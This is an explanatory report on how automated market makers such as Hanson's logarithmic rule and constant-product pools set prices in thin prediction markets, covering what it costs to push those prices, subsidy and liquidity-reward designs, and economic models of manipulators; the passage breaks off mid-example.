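# Automated market makers in thin prediction markets, and who can move their prices

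## What a prediction market price is, and what makes a market thin

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. Usually, a Yes share pays 1 (a dollar, or a unit of play money) if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No share pays 1 in the opposite case. Together the two shares always pay exactly 1, so their prices add up to roughly 1. If Yes shares in "Will the incumbent win?" trade at 0.37, people read that as a 37% chance of a win. Researchers and sponsors care about such markets mainly for these forecasts.

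For years, prediction markets were small academic projects. The best known, the Iowa Electronic Markets, came closer to US presidential results than the major opinion polls of the day in 451 of 596 comparisons. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, cites this record as evidence that betting can pool scattered information. Commercial platforms have since made the business large. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, report that combined monthly trading on two of them, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026.

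### From price to probability

Suppose a Yes share costs 0.50 and a trader believes the event has a 60% chance. By her estimate the share pays 0.60 on average, so she buys, which raises the price. Someone who believes the chance is 40% buys No for the same reason, which lowers the Yes price. The price settles where buying on the two sides balances.

That resting point depends on how traders treat risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked it out for logarithmic utility, in which a given percentage gain matters equally to rich and poor. A trader with wealth y and belief q, facing a price p, buys y(q − p) / [p(1 − p)] shares, where a negative number means a bet on No. Purchases across all traders must sum to zero, so p equals the average belief weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, p is the unweighted average belief.

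The weighting matters much more when one trader is far richer than the rest. If nine traders with 100 units each put the probability at 40%, and a tenth with 2,100 units puts it at 80%, the average belief is 44%, but the formula gives a price of 68%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this could be useful, since people who forecast well may grow rich by it. But a whale (a trader with far more money than the others) who knows nothing gets the same influence. The derivation also assumes that each trader is too small to move the price, which is the first assumption to fail in a thin market.

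Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, had already objected that a price need not reveal traders' average belief. Suppose traders care only about expected winnings, have equal wealth, and stake all of it on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 0.33, a dollar buys three Yes shares but only one and a half No shares, so supply meets demand only if twice as many people bet No as bet Yes. This shows only that a third of the traders put the chance above 33%. Their average belief could be anywhere from about 11% to 56%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that staking everything on a slight expected gain is extreme. They found that when traders are ordinarily cautious and their beliefs spread over about ten percentage points, the price is typically within one percentage point of the average belief, with the largest gaps at prices near 0 and 1.

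A price that accurately averages traders' beliefs can still be wrong, so researchers also compare prices with outcomes. The usual test is calibration, meaning that events given probability p should happen with frequency p (*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, 2026). For Kalshi's sports contracts, *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that prices matched outcomes well in the middle of a contract's life but diverged sharply close to expiry. Low prices are especially hard to interpret, and a price of 0.04 is at best a rough guide to a 4% chance. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) calculated that Polymarket buyers who paid less than 10 cents a share and held to the end would have lost 19 cents per dollar spent. However, the margin of error on that figure includes zero, and the loss becomes a 4% gain if related contracts are grouped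 by event and each event counts equally.

### Why a thin market struggles to produce a price

All of this assumes that people trade. When they don't, the market has what Hanson called the "thin market problem". Suppose one person knows something about a question, and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing about it. Nobody sensible will take the other side of her bet, so an ordinary market never picks up her information. Leaving an offer open is also risky, because a quicker trader may accept it after news has made its price wrong. Chen and Pennock, in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem, in which few people come because few people are there. They add that an order posted in an empty market reveals what its owner believes, with little chance of a trade in return.

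A market is thin when little money is ready to trade now. As the play-money platform Manifold explains in *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?*, past volume is a poor guide to this. Even if traders have already exchanged 100,000 units on a question, those stakes are locked in their holders' accounts, and a new order still needs a person or program willing to trade against it now. Large platforms have thin markets too. In *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use*, Baird-Remba (2026) reported that patchy trading in contracts on financial events gave individual trades an outsize effect on the price.

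### The same bet in an order book and against an automated market maker

An order book is a list of offers to buy and sell that traders have posted. A new order trades against the best-priced offer first, then the next best. If several offers have the same price, the earliest usually trades first. The platform doesn't set the price. According to Polymarket, a new question there has no price until, say, one person offers $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No. Polymarket then turns their combined dollar into one Yes share and one No share.

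Suppose the best offer to buy Yes shares is at 0.45, and sellers are offering 20 shares at 0.55, 30 at 0.60 and 40 at 0.75. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers, here 50%. A bettor then spends 50 units on Yes and gets 78 shares: all those offered at 0.55 and 0.60, and 28 at 0.75. The gap between the best buying and selling offers is now 0.30. When the gap exceeds 0.10, Polymarket displays the last traded price instead of the midpoint, so the displayed chance jumps from 50% to 75%. If no one had been offering to sell, the bettor could not have bought any shares.

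An automated market maker is a program that always quotes a price and moves it by formula after every trade. Rasooly and Rozzi, two economists who ran a field experiment on Manifold, describe one such formula, the constant-product rule, in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). A sponsor puts in 100 units, and the program converts them into 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares. Because the two stocks are equal, the price is 50%. When the bettor pays 50 units, the program adds 50 shares to each stock, then gives him enough Yes shares to bring the product of the two stocks back to 10,000. He gets 83 Yes shares, the program keeps 67 Yes and 150 No, and the price rises to 69%. The table compares these bets with 50-unit bets where there is more money on the other side.

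| Where the 50 units go, starting from 50% | Yes shares bought | Average price paid | Displayed chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order book with three small offers | 78 | 0.64 | 75% |
| Order book with 1,000 shares on offer at 0.51 | 98 | 0.51 | 50% |
| Automated market maker, 100 units from the sponsor | 83 | 0.60 | 69% |
| Automated market maker, 1,000 units from the sponsor | 98 | 0.51 | 52% |

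The two mechanisms also differ in how a trader can correct the price. Someone who still believes the probability is 50% can buy No from the automated market maker at prices starting from 0.31, and her purchases bring the Yes price back down. In the thin order book, nobody is bidding 0.75 for Yes, so she can't make the equivalent trade. She can only post an offer to sell Yes at a lower price, which corrects the displayed price, and wait for a buyer.

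### The subsidy and who pays it

The sponsor's 100 units are a subsidy, money the sponsor is prepared to lose so that others can trade. If the event happens, the program's 67 Yes shares pay 67, and the sponsor loses 33, which is the bettor's profit. If it doesn't, the 150 No shares pay 150, and the sponsor gains 50. Sponsors can't count on a gain, because people tend to bet when they think they know something. Chen and Pennock treat the loss as the price of gathering information, and a sensible sponsor caps it in advance. Under the constant-product rule, the most a sponsor can lose is the amount it put in.

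In Hanson's proposal, a patron who wants the forecast pays. On Manifold, the person who asks the question pays a creation fee that goes into the pool. Anyone may add more, though Manifold warns contributors to expect a loss. The creator gets back only part of the fee, and Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?* gives the rule of thumb that the more correct the final price, the smaller that part is. A larger pool makes it harder for one person to skew the price with a big bet. It also lets an informed trader earn more by correcting an error, including one caused by such a bet.

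### The platforms

Most evidence from field experiments on pushing prices comes from Manifold. Users there bet in mana, a play currency they cannot convert to cash. Anyone can write a question, and the writer later decides how it resolves. Orders go first to offers that other users have posted and then to an automated market maker. A user who thinks an event has at most a 30% chance can leave a standing bet on No at that price, which absorbs attempts to push the market higher until the money behind the bet runs out. Rasooly and Rozzi report that the platform had around 10,000 active users when they ran their main experiment.

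Polymarket, founded in 2020, takes bets in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar and records every trade on a public blockchain, so researchers can follow individual accounts. It began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book, as MEXC's *From AMM to Order Book* describes. Kalshi, an order-book exchange, opened in 2021 as the first fully regulated prediction market in the United States, under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Metaculus also produces forecasts, but its users state the probabilities they believe instead of trading, as *Predicting the future with the power of the internet* explains. It has no market price to push, and traders elsewhere can check their own forecasts against it.

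### Three things people call manipulation

Price manipulation means trading to change the displayed price. A large sincere bet looks identical on the screen.

A trader can also change the event being bet on. White's *Prediction markets are booming. Oversight is barely there* recounts how the investor Bill Ackman publicly suggested that Eric Adams, then running for mayor of New York, place a large bet on his rival Andrew Cuomo and then withdraw from the race. The bet would have moved the price in the right direction, because Adams's withdrawal would have made a Cuomo win more likely.

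A trader can also change the settlement, the reading that decides who gets paid. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays if Bitcoin ends the window no lower than it began. After the contract launched in February 2026, Dai and colleagues found that net orders on the Binance exchange jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the price movement reversed within the next ten seconds. They attribute $8.2 million of winnings over two months to 821 accounts, but they selected those accounts by profit, so some may have been lucky. The late jump in orders largely disappeared after August 2026, when Polymarket began settling on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds.

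Better settlement rules and bans on insiders address those last two problems. This report focuses on price manipulation because the formula and the subsidy directly determine how much a trade moves the price.

### Why anyone would push a price

Publicity is the oldest motive for moving a market's price. Rasooly and Rozzi note that politicians used to bet on themselves to make their chances look better. Market prices now reach a larger audience. The Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026) reported that media, investors and voters increasingly cite Polymarket and Kalshi, and that experts warn a few hundred dollars can move some prices.

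Side bets can also give a trader a reason to push the price. The trader may hold stock, or a larger position on a second platform, that gains value when the displayed probability rises. Any loss from pushing the price is then a cost of the bigger trade, so the usual argument that manipulators lose money and give up is much weaker.

Hanson wanted markets to inform company boards by estimating, for example, what the share price would be if the company dismissed its chief executive. The chief executive would then have an obvious reason to try to move that estimate by trading. Worry about such manipulation contributed to the 2003 cancellation of the Policy Analysis Market, a US government-backed project on Middle Eastern affairs. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned that manipulation, especially with few participants, could give "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm".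 Rasooly and Rozzi add that the market would not have let anyone bet on the place or time of an attack.

How worrying this is depends on how much it costs to push a price and how long the change lasts before corrective traders (people who bet against a price that now looks wrong) undo it. Someone who only wants a headline may need the change to last just an hour. A push doesn't necessarily make the forecast worse, because the chance to profit from a manipulator's mistakes may attract better-informed traders. A distorted price does harm by misleading people who believe it, so it also matters whether outsiders can tell a thin market from a deep one.

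## What it costs to move a price against an automated market maker

An automated market maker's formula sets in advance how far each bet moves the price. It therefore also sets how much it costs to move the price and how much another trader can earn by moving it back. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) is the easiest formula to work through, because both amounts follow from a few lines of algebra.

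### How the logarithmic rule sets a price

Hanson began with scoring rules, which pay a single forecaster according to the probability she assigned to the outcome that occurred. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigned probability r to that outcome receives a fixed sum plus b·ln(r), where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a number the sponsor chooses. If she cares only about her average winnings, she does best by reporting the probabilities she believes.

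Hanson turned the rule into a market by letting anyone replace the latest report. The newcomer receives the payment for her own report and pays what the rule owes the person before her. Someone who raises a forecast from 50% to 55% therefore gains b·ln(0.55/0.50) if the event happens and loses b·ln(0.50/0.45) if it doesn't. The payments between successive traders cancel out, so what the sponsor owes depends only on the first and last reports, as Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*.

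A platform can run the same rule by selling shares, and Chen and Pennock consider this version the most natural to implement. Let y be the number of Yes shares that traders hold and n the number of No shares. The market maker keeps track of a cost function:

C(y, n) = b·ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the increase in C when buying shares and receives the decrease in C when selling them. When the question settles, each winning share pays 1.

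The price of Yes is what a tiny additional Yes share costs, which is the slope of C as y increases:

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

If traders hold equal numbers of Yes and No shares, p is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives y − n = b·ln(p/(1 − p)), so the price depends only on how many more Yes shares than No shares traders hold. The larger b is, the more shares a trader must buy to move the price by a given amount.

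The same function limits the sponsor's loss. Suppose the market opens at 50% with nobody holding any shares, so that C starts at b·ln 2. If the event happens, the sponsor owes y and has collected C(y, n) − b·ln 2. C(y, n) is larger than y, because e^(y/b) + e^(n/b) is larger than e^(y/b), so the sponsor loses less than b·ln 2. The same argument applies if the event doesn't happen. With b = 100, the loss stays below 69.3.

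That limit applies to a market that opens at 50%. Hanson advises sponsors to open at the probability they believe, which minimizes their expected loss. A sponsor who opens at 5% with b = 100 could lose up to 300 if the event happens, but if 5% is the right probability, her expected loss is at most about 20.

### What a push costs

Someone who pushes the price up from p to q buys only Yes shares, so n stays the same. From the price formula, 1 − p = e^(n/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). Taking logarithms gives C = n − b·ln(1 − p). The pusher pays the change in C:

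cost = b·ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

With b = 100, moving the price from 50% to 55% costs 100·ln(0.50/0.45), or about 10.5, and buys 20.1 Yes shares. The trader makes 9.5 if the event happens and loses 10.5 if it doesn't. If 50% was the right probability, he loses 0.50 on average.

In general, if p is right, the pusher's expected loss is b·D(p‖q), where

D(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

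D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how much worse q is than p as a forecast when p is true. It is zero when q equals p and roughly (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)) when the gap is small, so doubling the size of a small push roughly quadruples its expected cost.

A corrective trader who buys No shares until the price is back at p has an expected gain of b·D(p‖q), which equals the pusher's expected loss. In the example, she pays 9.5 for 20.1 No shares. Together, the two traders have paid 20.1 for 20.1 Yes shares and 20.1 No shares, and the market maker will pay out 20.1 on them whatever happens. The two trades therefore leave the sponsor with no gain or loss, and whatever the corrective trader wins comes from the pusher.

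The table gives the figures for larger pushes, with b = 100 and 50% as the right probability.

| Price after the push | Pusher pays | Pusher's expected loss | Corrective trader pays | Her expected return on that stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10.5 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 60% | 22.3 | 2.0 | 18.2 | 11% |
| 70% | 51.1 | 8.7 | 33.6 | 26% |
| 90% | 160.9 | 51.1 | 58.8 | 87% |

A trader's motive doesn't affect these calculations. If the true chance was 60%, the bettor who moved the price from 50% to 55% has an expected gain of 1.50, even if he only wanted to generate a headline.

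The logarithmic rule Hanson chose also prevents a cheaper way of moving a price. Some markets let people bet on one event conditional on another, such as rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday. Under other scoring rules, that bet can also change the market's probability of rain on Monday, even though the bettor has staked nothing on it. Hanson proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule prevents this and so makes traders risk money on any probability they want to move.

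### Why a small subsidy leaves a push uncorrected

With b = 100, the sponsor can lose up to 69.3. If the true chance is 50%, pushing the price from 50% to 55% costs the pusher 0.50 on average, and whoever pushes it back gains 0.50 on average. Few people would read a question's rules for that, let alone research it. The corrective trade is also profitable on average only if the true chance is below 52.5%, so a trader whose estimate could be off by five points can't tell whether it is worth making.

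She then has to wait for a profit. Selling her No shares straight back to the market maker would move the price back to 55% and return exactly the 9.5 she paid, because the cost of a given change in holdings is the same however a trader makes it. She gains only if the question settles in her favour or somebody else moves the price further in her direction. If settlement is two years away, her 5% expected return becomes about 2.6% a year, on a bet that loses the whole stake half the time.

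If nobody corrects the price and the market charges no trading fees, the pusher can sell his shares back the next day and recover the full 10.5. He will have displayed a false price overnight and lost only the use of his money, though he took the risk that somebody would trade before he sold.

Suppose other traders do correct the price and he pushes it up again. Each time, he buys 20 Yes shares at an average price of 0.525, and they buy 20 No shares at an average of 0.475. After 100 rounds he has spent 1,054 and they have spent 953, for a combined expected profit of about 50. If he has more money than they are willing to tie up, the price stays at 55%.

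A sponsor can raise b, which multiplies every amount in the table and leaves the percentage returns unchanged. If correcting a five-point error has to earn somebody 50 to be worth an hour's work, b must be about 10,000, and the sponsor must be prepared to lose 6,900. The pusher would then spend about 1,050 on the same push and lose 50 on average. The subsidy mainly buys a bigger reward for corrective traders, but when the error is small, that reward is a tiny fraction of the subsidy.

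### The same push against a constant-product market maker

A constant-product market maker holds Y Yes shares and N No shares and keeps the product Y·N constant. The price of Yes is p = N / (Y + N), so the odds p/(1 − p) equal N/Y. If L = √(Y·N), then N = L·√(p/(1 − p)) and Y = L·√((1 − p)/p).

A bettor on Yes takes nothing out of the No stock, so that stock grows by exactly what he pays:

cost = L·(√(q/(1 − q)) − √(p/(1 − p)))

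If the market maker starts with 1,000 Yes and 1,000 No shares, L = 1,000. To move the price from 50% to 55%, a trader must raise the No stock to 1,105.5, which costs 105.5. The Yes stock falls to 904.5, and the trader ends up with 201 Yes shares. If 50% was right, those shares are worth 100.5 on average, so the trader expects to lose about 5.0. Another trader who moves the price back to 50% expects to gain the same amount.

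These are almost exactly the figures for an LMSR with b = 1,000, because the two formulas have the same depth at 50% when b equals L. However, the LMSR sponsor's loss is always below 693, whereas the constant-product sponsor can lose nearly all of the 1,000 she put in. The extra money provides depth at prices far from 50%. The middle column of the table shows an LMSR with the same maximum loss of 1,000, which makes b about 1,443.

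| | LMSR, b = 1,000 | LMSR, b = 1,443 | Constant product, 1,000 of each share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's greatest loss | 693 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Push from 50% to 55% | 105 | 152 | 106 |
| Push from 50% to 90% | 1,609 | 2,322 | 2,000 |
| Push from 90% to 95% | 693 | 1,000 | 1,359 |

For the same maximum loss, the LMSR is deeper between about 14% and 86%, and the constant-product rule is deeper outside that range. Chen and Pennock proved that no market maker can be deeper than another at every price if both have the same maximum loss. A sponsor therefore has to decide at which prices a push would do the most harm, and that decision matters most for questions whose honest price is a few percent.

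Chen and Pennock's framework also explains the difference. They describe market makers that set prices so that their expected utility never changes. Negative exponential utility produces the LMSR. With logarithmic utility and even starting odds, the market maker keeps ½·ln(Y) + ½·ln(N) constant, which is the same as keeping Y times N constant. Under negative exponential utility, the market maker's tolerance for risk doesn't depend on its wealth, so b never changes. Under logarithmic utility, tolerance grows with wealth, and a push away from 50% adds more shares to one stock than it takes from the other. Each share traded then moves the price as it would in an LMSR whose b is the average of the two stocks. In the example, that average rises from 1,000 at 50% to 1,667 at 90%.

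### Choosing b before anyone has traded

The sponsor of an LMSR has to choose b before knowing how many people will trade. Li and Vaughan warn in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* that if prices respond too quickly to trades, they will fluctuate widely in an active market. If prices respond too slowly, traders may not have enough money between them to move the price to what they collectively believe. Li and Vaughan report that practitioners regard choosing b as a "black art".

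Suppose an event has an 80% chance, the price is 50%, and twenty traders who know the true chance have 50 units each. With b = 10, a single 10-unit bet moves the price from 50% to 82%, so anyone with a little money can distort the forecast. With b = 100, the first two informed traders bring the price to 80% for 92 units between them, and the other eighteen can't expect to profit by trading. With b = 10,000, all twenty can spend everything they have and the price reaches only 55%. Their expected profit is about 53% of their stakes, but anyone reading the price learns little.

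A wealthy pusher is much less constrained. At b = 10,000, a trader who spends 10,000 units takes the price from 50% to 82%. If those same twenty people now believe that 50% is right and stake their combined 1,000 units on No, they bring it back only to 74%. A large b makes both pushes and corrections expensive, so it protects the forecast only when the people who would correct an error have, or can borrow, money in proportion to the pusher's.

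An LMSR market doesn't get deeper as more people trade. Li and Vaughan illustrate this with a market on a US presidential election. A trader who arrives after others have bought 100 Democratic shares and no Republican shares pays the same price as one who arrives after they have bought 10,100 Democratic and 10,000 Republican shares, and her trade moves the price by the same amount. With b = 100, the Democratic price is 73% in both cases, even though traders in the second case have bought about 20,000 shares, split almost evenly between the parties.

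### Market makers that deepen with trading

Li and Vaughan describe a remedy that Othman and colleagues proposed in 2010. It uses the LMSR formula but replaces the fixed b with α times the total number of shares sold, so the price becomes steadily harder to move as trading continues. If α is 0.05, b is 5 after 100 shares have been sold and 1,005 after 20,100.

In exchange, the prices of Yes and No add up to more than 1. At α = 0.05 and evenly divided holdings, each costs about 0.535. The market maker keeps the excess as a margin, which can make it profitable. Traders can't sell shares back, because someone could then sell one of each for more than 1 and keep the difference. A trader who wants to get out of Yes must buy No instead, at a worse price.

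The margin also discourages traders from correcting small price moves. Suppose traders hold 10,000 shares on each side, the right probability is 50%, and someone spends 55 units on 100 more Yes shares. Yes now costs 0.56 and No costs 0.51, which implies a probability of about 52% once the prices are scaled to add up to 1. A trader who is certain that 50% is right would expect to lose money by correcting this, because a No share worth 0.50 costs 0.51. Li and Vaughan proved that every design in their class that deepens with trading has a range of beliefs on which traders have no reason to act. The LMSR has no such range, because its Yes and No prices always add up to 1.

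This design also doesn't help much where few people trade. Its depth comes from past sales, so it is shallowest when the market opens. At α = 0.05, once traders have bought 100 Yes shares and none of No, the price is almost 100%. Li and Vaughan's own class of formulas reduces this problem by acting like a market maker with fixed depth at first and deepening only as sales accumulate. A thin market may never leave that first stage, in which case the sponsor's opening subsidy still determines how much it costs to move the price.

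Sponsors can also add money later, but doing so carelessly moves the price. For example, a constant-product pool with 500 Yes and 2,000 No shares prices Yes at 80%. If a sponsor adds 1,000 of each, the price falls to 67% without any new information. She could keep the price at 80% by throwing away 750 of the new Yes shares, but she would lose much of the value of her subsidy. Raising b from 100 to 200 in an LMSR priced at 80% also lowers the price to 67%, unless the platform adjusts the starting quantities to match.

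Manifold solves the problem for Yes/No questions with a generalised constant-product rule called Maniswap, which weights the two stocks unequally and keeps Y^w × N^(1 − w) constant. In the example, changing w from one half to two thirds keeps the price at 80% with every new share in the pool. In a 2025 post, *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares*, a Manifold user complained that questions with several answers lacked this feature and so wasted part of any added subsidy. Rasooly and Rozzi bet against Yes/No pools when they pushed prices on Manifold.

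Concentrating money is another way to get more depth from the same subsidy. A draft proposal by Manifold (2022), not in use by December of that year, would let contributors choose the range of probabilities in which their money is available for trades. This would spare them the heaviest losses, which come when news sends a price to 0 or 1. Moving the price within a well-funded range would cost more, but outside it a trader would face only the money others had placed there.

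### Paying people to post offers

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, sees a pattern in Polymarket's move from an automated market maker to an order book. A subsidised automated market maker is worth its cost while other traders are scarce, but once enough of them arrive, they quote prices themselves and the platform no longer needs to lose money. Polymarket and Kalshi still subsidise depth, but by paying traders to keep offers open.

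Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* sets out the current formula. In an eligible market, a program samples the order book at a random moment each minute and scores each qualifying offer. The score is the offer's size multiplied by ((v − s)/v)², where s is the offer's distance from the midpoint and v is the greatest distance that counts. If v is 3 cents, an offer for 100 shares 1 cent from the midpoint scores 44, and an offer for 200 shares 2 cents away scores 22. An offer 3 cents or more away scores nothing.

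The formula favours traders who quote on both sides. A trader's total for each minute is normally the lower of her scores on the two sides. Someone who quotes on only one side gets a third of the score, or nothing if the midpoint is below 10% or above 90%. Polymarket then divides each market's daily reward in proportion to the scores.

Kalshi's Liquidity Incentive Program uses the same idea with stricter conditions. It checks the order book once a second, and a check counts only if both sides hold a target number of contracts. Kalshi sets that target for each market at between 100 and 20,000. Rewards run from $1 to $1,000 per market per day. In Kalshi's example, a market offers $100 for a period but only 80% of the checks count, so a trader with a 20% share of the score receives $16 instead of $20.

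Both platforms have made it hard for a very small order to distort the scoring. Polymarket ignores orders below a minimum size when it calculates the midpoint used for scoring. Kalshi measures distance from the first price at which the accumulated offers reach a fifth of the target.

Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* (2024) required participating firms to quote both buying and selling prices continuously, with a maximum gap between them and a minimum size, though only in designated contracts and hours. A later Kalshi help page puts the requirement at 98% of each hour and lists stock indices, cryptocurrencies and sports as covered subjects. For most sports contracts, the duty ends when the game begins. Under Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program*, firms bid for the job by naming the smallest payment they would accept. In June 2026 the programme covered subjects such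 as oil prices, city temperatures and what Donald Trump would say, with one or two firms assigned to each series.

The people and firms making these offers can withdraw them. A trader on Polymarket who cancels her offers for the ten minutes around an announcement misses 10 of the day's 1,440 checks, which is less than 1% of her possible reward. The payments reward average depth over a day, so someone trying to move the price can choose a moment when there are few offers. The range of prices that earns rewards also moves with the midpoint, so if someone pushes the price from 50% to 55% and nobody reverses it, Polymarket starts paying for offers around 55%.

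An LMSR can't cancel its offers, and after each trade it quotes the next price on the same curve, regardless of the time or the news. To compare the two kinds of subsidy, take the sample market in Polymarket's documentation, which pays $100 a day throughout October 2026, or $3,100 in total. A sponsor willing to lose the same $3,100 could run an LMSR with b of about 4,470. Pushing its price from 50% to 55% would cost $471 at any time of day, and another $471 each time traders moved it back to 50%. The sponsor might also get some of her money back. If the LMSR ended the month at 90%, and that probability was correct, her expected loss would be about $1,650.

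The depth that $3,100 in rewards attracts depends on how many traders compete for the money and how much risk they see in the question, so it has to be measured in each market. The rewards can attract a lot of depth in busy contracts, because traders there also earn the gap between buying and selling prices and need little extra incentive. Platforms can also stop paying. Polymarket set aside up to $1 million for its short-term cryptocurrency contracts while it changed how they settled in August 2026, then ended the scheme. Kalshi's incentive programme runs until 1 January 2027, but the company reserves the right to end it sooner.

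Rewards can also attract traders who fake activity. In August 2026, staff at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, issued an advisory on reward programmes. According to a summary by Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026), *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*, staff want exchanges to look for wash trading, in which someone trades with himself to collect a reward. They also warn that a programme that guarantees profits or covers losses may encourage artificial trading. Payments for offers left standing are harder to abuse in this way than payments for volume, because anyone may accept the offer.

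### Small traders, whales and fast bots

The formula helps a lone informed trader most. If the price is 50% and she knows the chance is 80%, an LMSR with b = 100 lets her spend 92 units for an expected profit of 19 without finding anyone who disagrees with her. In an order book with no offers, she would earn nothing. A platform can afford to offer an automated market maker on a very large number of questions. Hanson's example is the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money site that used them for bets on thousands of films and film stars.

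A small formula-based market is easy for a whale to move, because he knows the cost in advance and the market maker can't refuse the trade. An order book is less predictable. It may hold a large offer that stops the price from moving further, or it may be nearly empty at quiet hours. With an LMSR, the whale can calculate his exact worst-case loss before he starts, which is useful if he expects to profit from a side bet elsewhere.

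Fast bots can profit from news because an automated market maker doesn't change its price until someone trades. Suppose an announcement raises the true chance from 50% to 95%. An LMSR still offers Yes from 50% upwards, and with b = 100 the first trader to buy up to 95% expects to make 49 units. The sponsor can expect to lose the same amount, which is most of her maximum subsidy, for information that everyone would have had a minute later.

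Bots can also profit from other people's trades if they see them in advance. Suppose a trader is about to buy 20 Yes shares at b = 100, which would cost her 10.5. A bot buys 20 shares first, then sells them after her purchase pushes the price higher. She pays 11.5, and the bot keeps the difference without needing a view on the question. Aldridge describes this "sandwich attack" as an ongoing problem on public blockchains, where pending trades are visible and whoever arranges them can insert their own. The attack works because the bot can use the market maker's formula to calculate the prices in advance.

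On an order book, traders who post offers lose money when they are slow to update them. Aldridge describes how this leads share-trading firms to spend heavily to be the first to hit an outdated offer or cancel their own. Scoring rewards every second or every minute also favors software that can requote constantly, so much of the reward money is likely to go to professional firms. On its help page, Kalshi promises its designated market makers reduced fees, different position limits and "enhanced access". The 2026 advisory warns exchanges against selective perks of this kind, including faster market data and better programming access.

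## What economic models predict when someone trades to mislead

A trader who reverses a manipulator's push on the price profits, on average, at the manipulator's expense. But that trader must first notice the push, decide that the new price is wrong and have money to spare. Economists model this by specifying what traders know, own and want, then working out the resulting price. Their models reach different conclusions about whether a manipulator harms the forecast, mostly because they make different assumptions about what the other traders can learn and how much they can spend.

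### How a manipulator could make the price more accurate

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) starts from the economist Albert Kyle's model of share trading. An informed trader knows what the asset is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its worth. Dealers see only the total of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the asset's worth given that total. Without the noise traders, dealers could infer the informed trader's information from her order, and she would earn nothing from it.

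Hanson and Oprea model a market with a manipulator who has a target price and is worse off the further the actual price is from it. The other traders don't know his target exactly. If they expect him to buy about 100 shares, they subtract 100 from total orders before interpreting them, so his average target has no effect on the price. The part of his buying that they can't predict acts as extra noise, which raises informed traders' profits, so more people try to find out the truth.

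The standard formulas for Kyle's model illustrate the size of these effects. Suppose that learning the truth costs 10 units and that one informed trader would earn 15. Two would earn only 7 each, so only one person does the research. A manipulator then doubles the typical size of the noise. Two informed traders can now earn 14 each, but a third would bring everyone's earnings below 10, so two people do the research. The table shows how much of the original uncertainty (measured as variance) remains once the price has formed, along with two cases where the argument fails.

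| Situation | Informed traders | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 1 | 50% |
| Others know about him, and anyone can pay to learn the truth | 2 | 33% |
| Others know about him, but nobody else can learn the truth | 1 | 50% |
| Nobody knows about him | 1 | 125% |

In the last row, the market price is less accurate than the starting guess because the dealers treat his orders as information and react to them twice as strongly as they should.

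In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson defended the idea against the journalist Matt Yglesias, who expected coal and oil interests to corrupt any market on climate change. Hanson granted that a particular purchase moves the price when others suspect the buyer may know something, but his claim is about the average over everything a manipulator might want and everything the others might know. He added that this "isn't an absolute guarantee", since the theory makes assumptions.

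Those assumptions matter a lot in a thin market. An earlier draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), assumes that traders are indifferent to risk. When the noise doubles in Kyle's model, the dealers take on twice as many shares for the same change in price, and they always have the money to do so. An LMSR can't adjust this way because b is fixed and the formula treats every order alike, so other traders have to correct for a suspicious purchase by betting against it.

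In *Manipulating futures markets* (2004), the blogger Bayesian Investor objected that real traders dislike risk. The reply on the same page was that people in thin markets stake far less than they own, so they should nearly ignore the risk. This is reasonable for someone with savings who bets 50 dollars once, but less convincing when a rich trader keeps buying, since trading against him may take more than the others are willing to lose. Laboratory evidence is also mixed on this point. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators could destroy the accuracy of prices.

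### When the informed trader is the one with a motive

In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator has no special information, and other people can find out the truth without him. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, studies a harder case, in which the person with the information also wants to mislead. In its example, a public health agency runs a market on the coming flu season and orders vaccine according to the price. A vaccine maker may know something useful about flu, but it also earns more if the forecast is high.

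In the model, Alice trades once in an LMSR, then Bob trades once, and the market closes. Bob knows how much Alice gains outside the market from a higher final price. For example, suppose the liquidity parameter b is 100 and Alice's private news is equally likely to be good or bad. Good news makes the right probability 60%, and bad news makes it 40%. Bob has no news of his own, and each percentage point on the final price is worth 1 unit to Alice.

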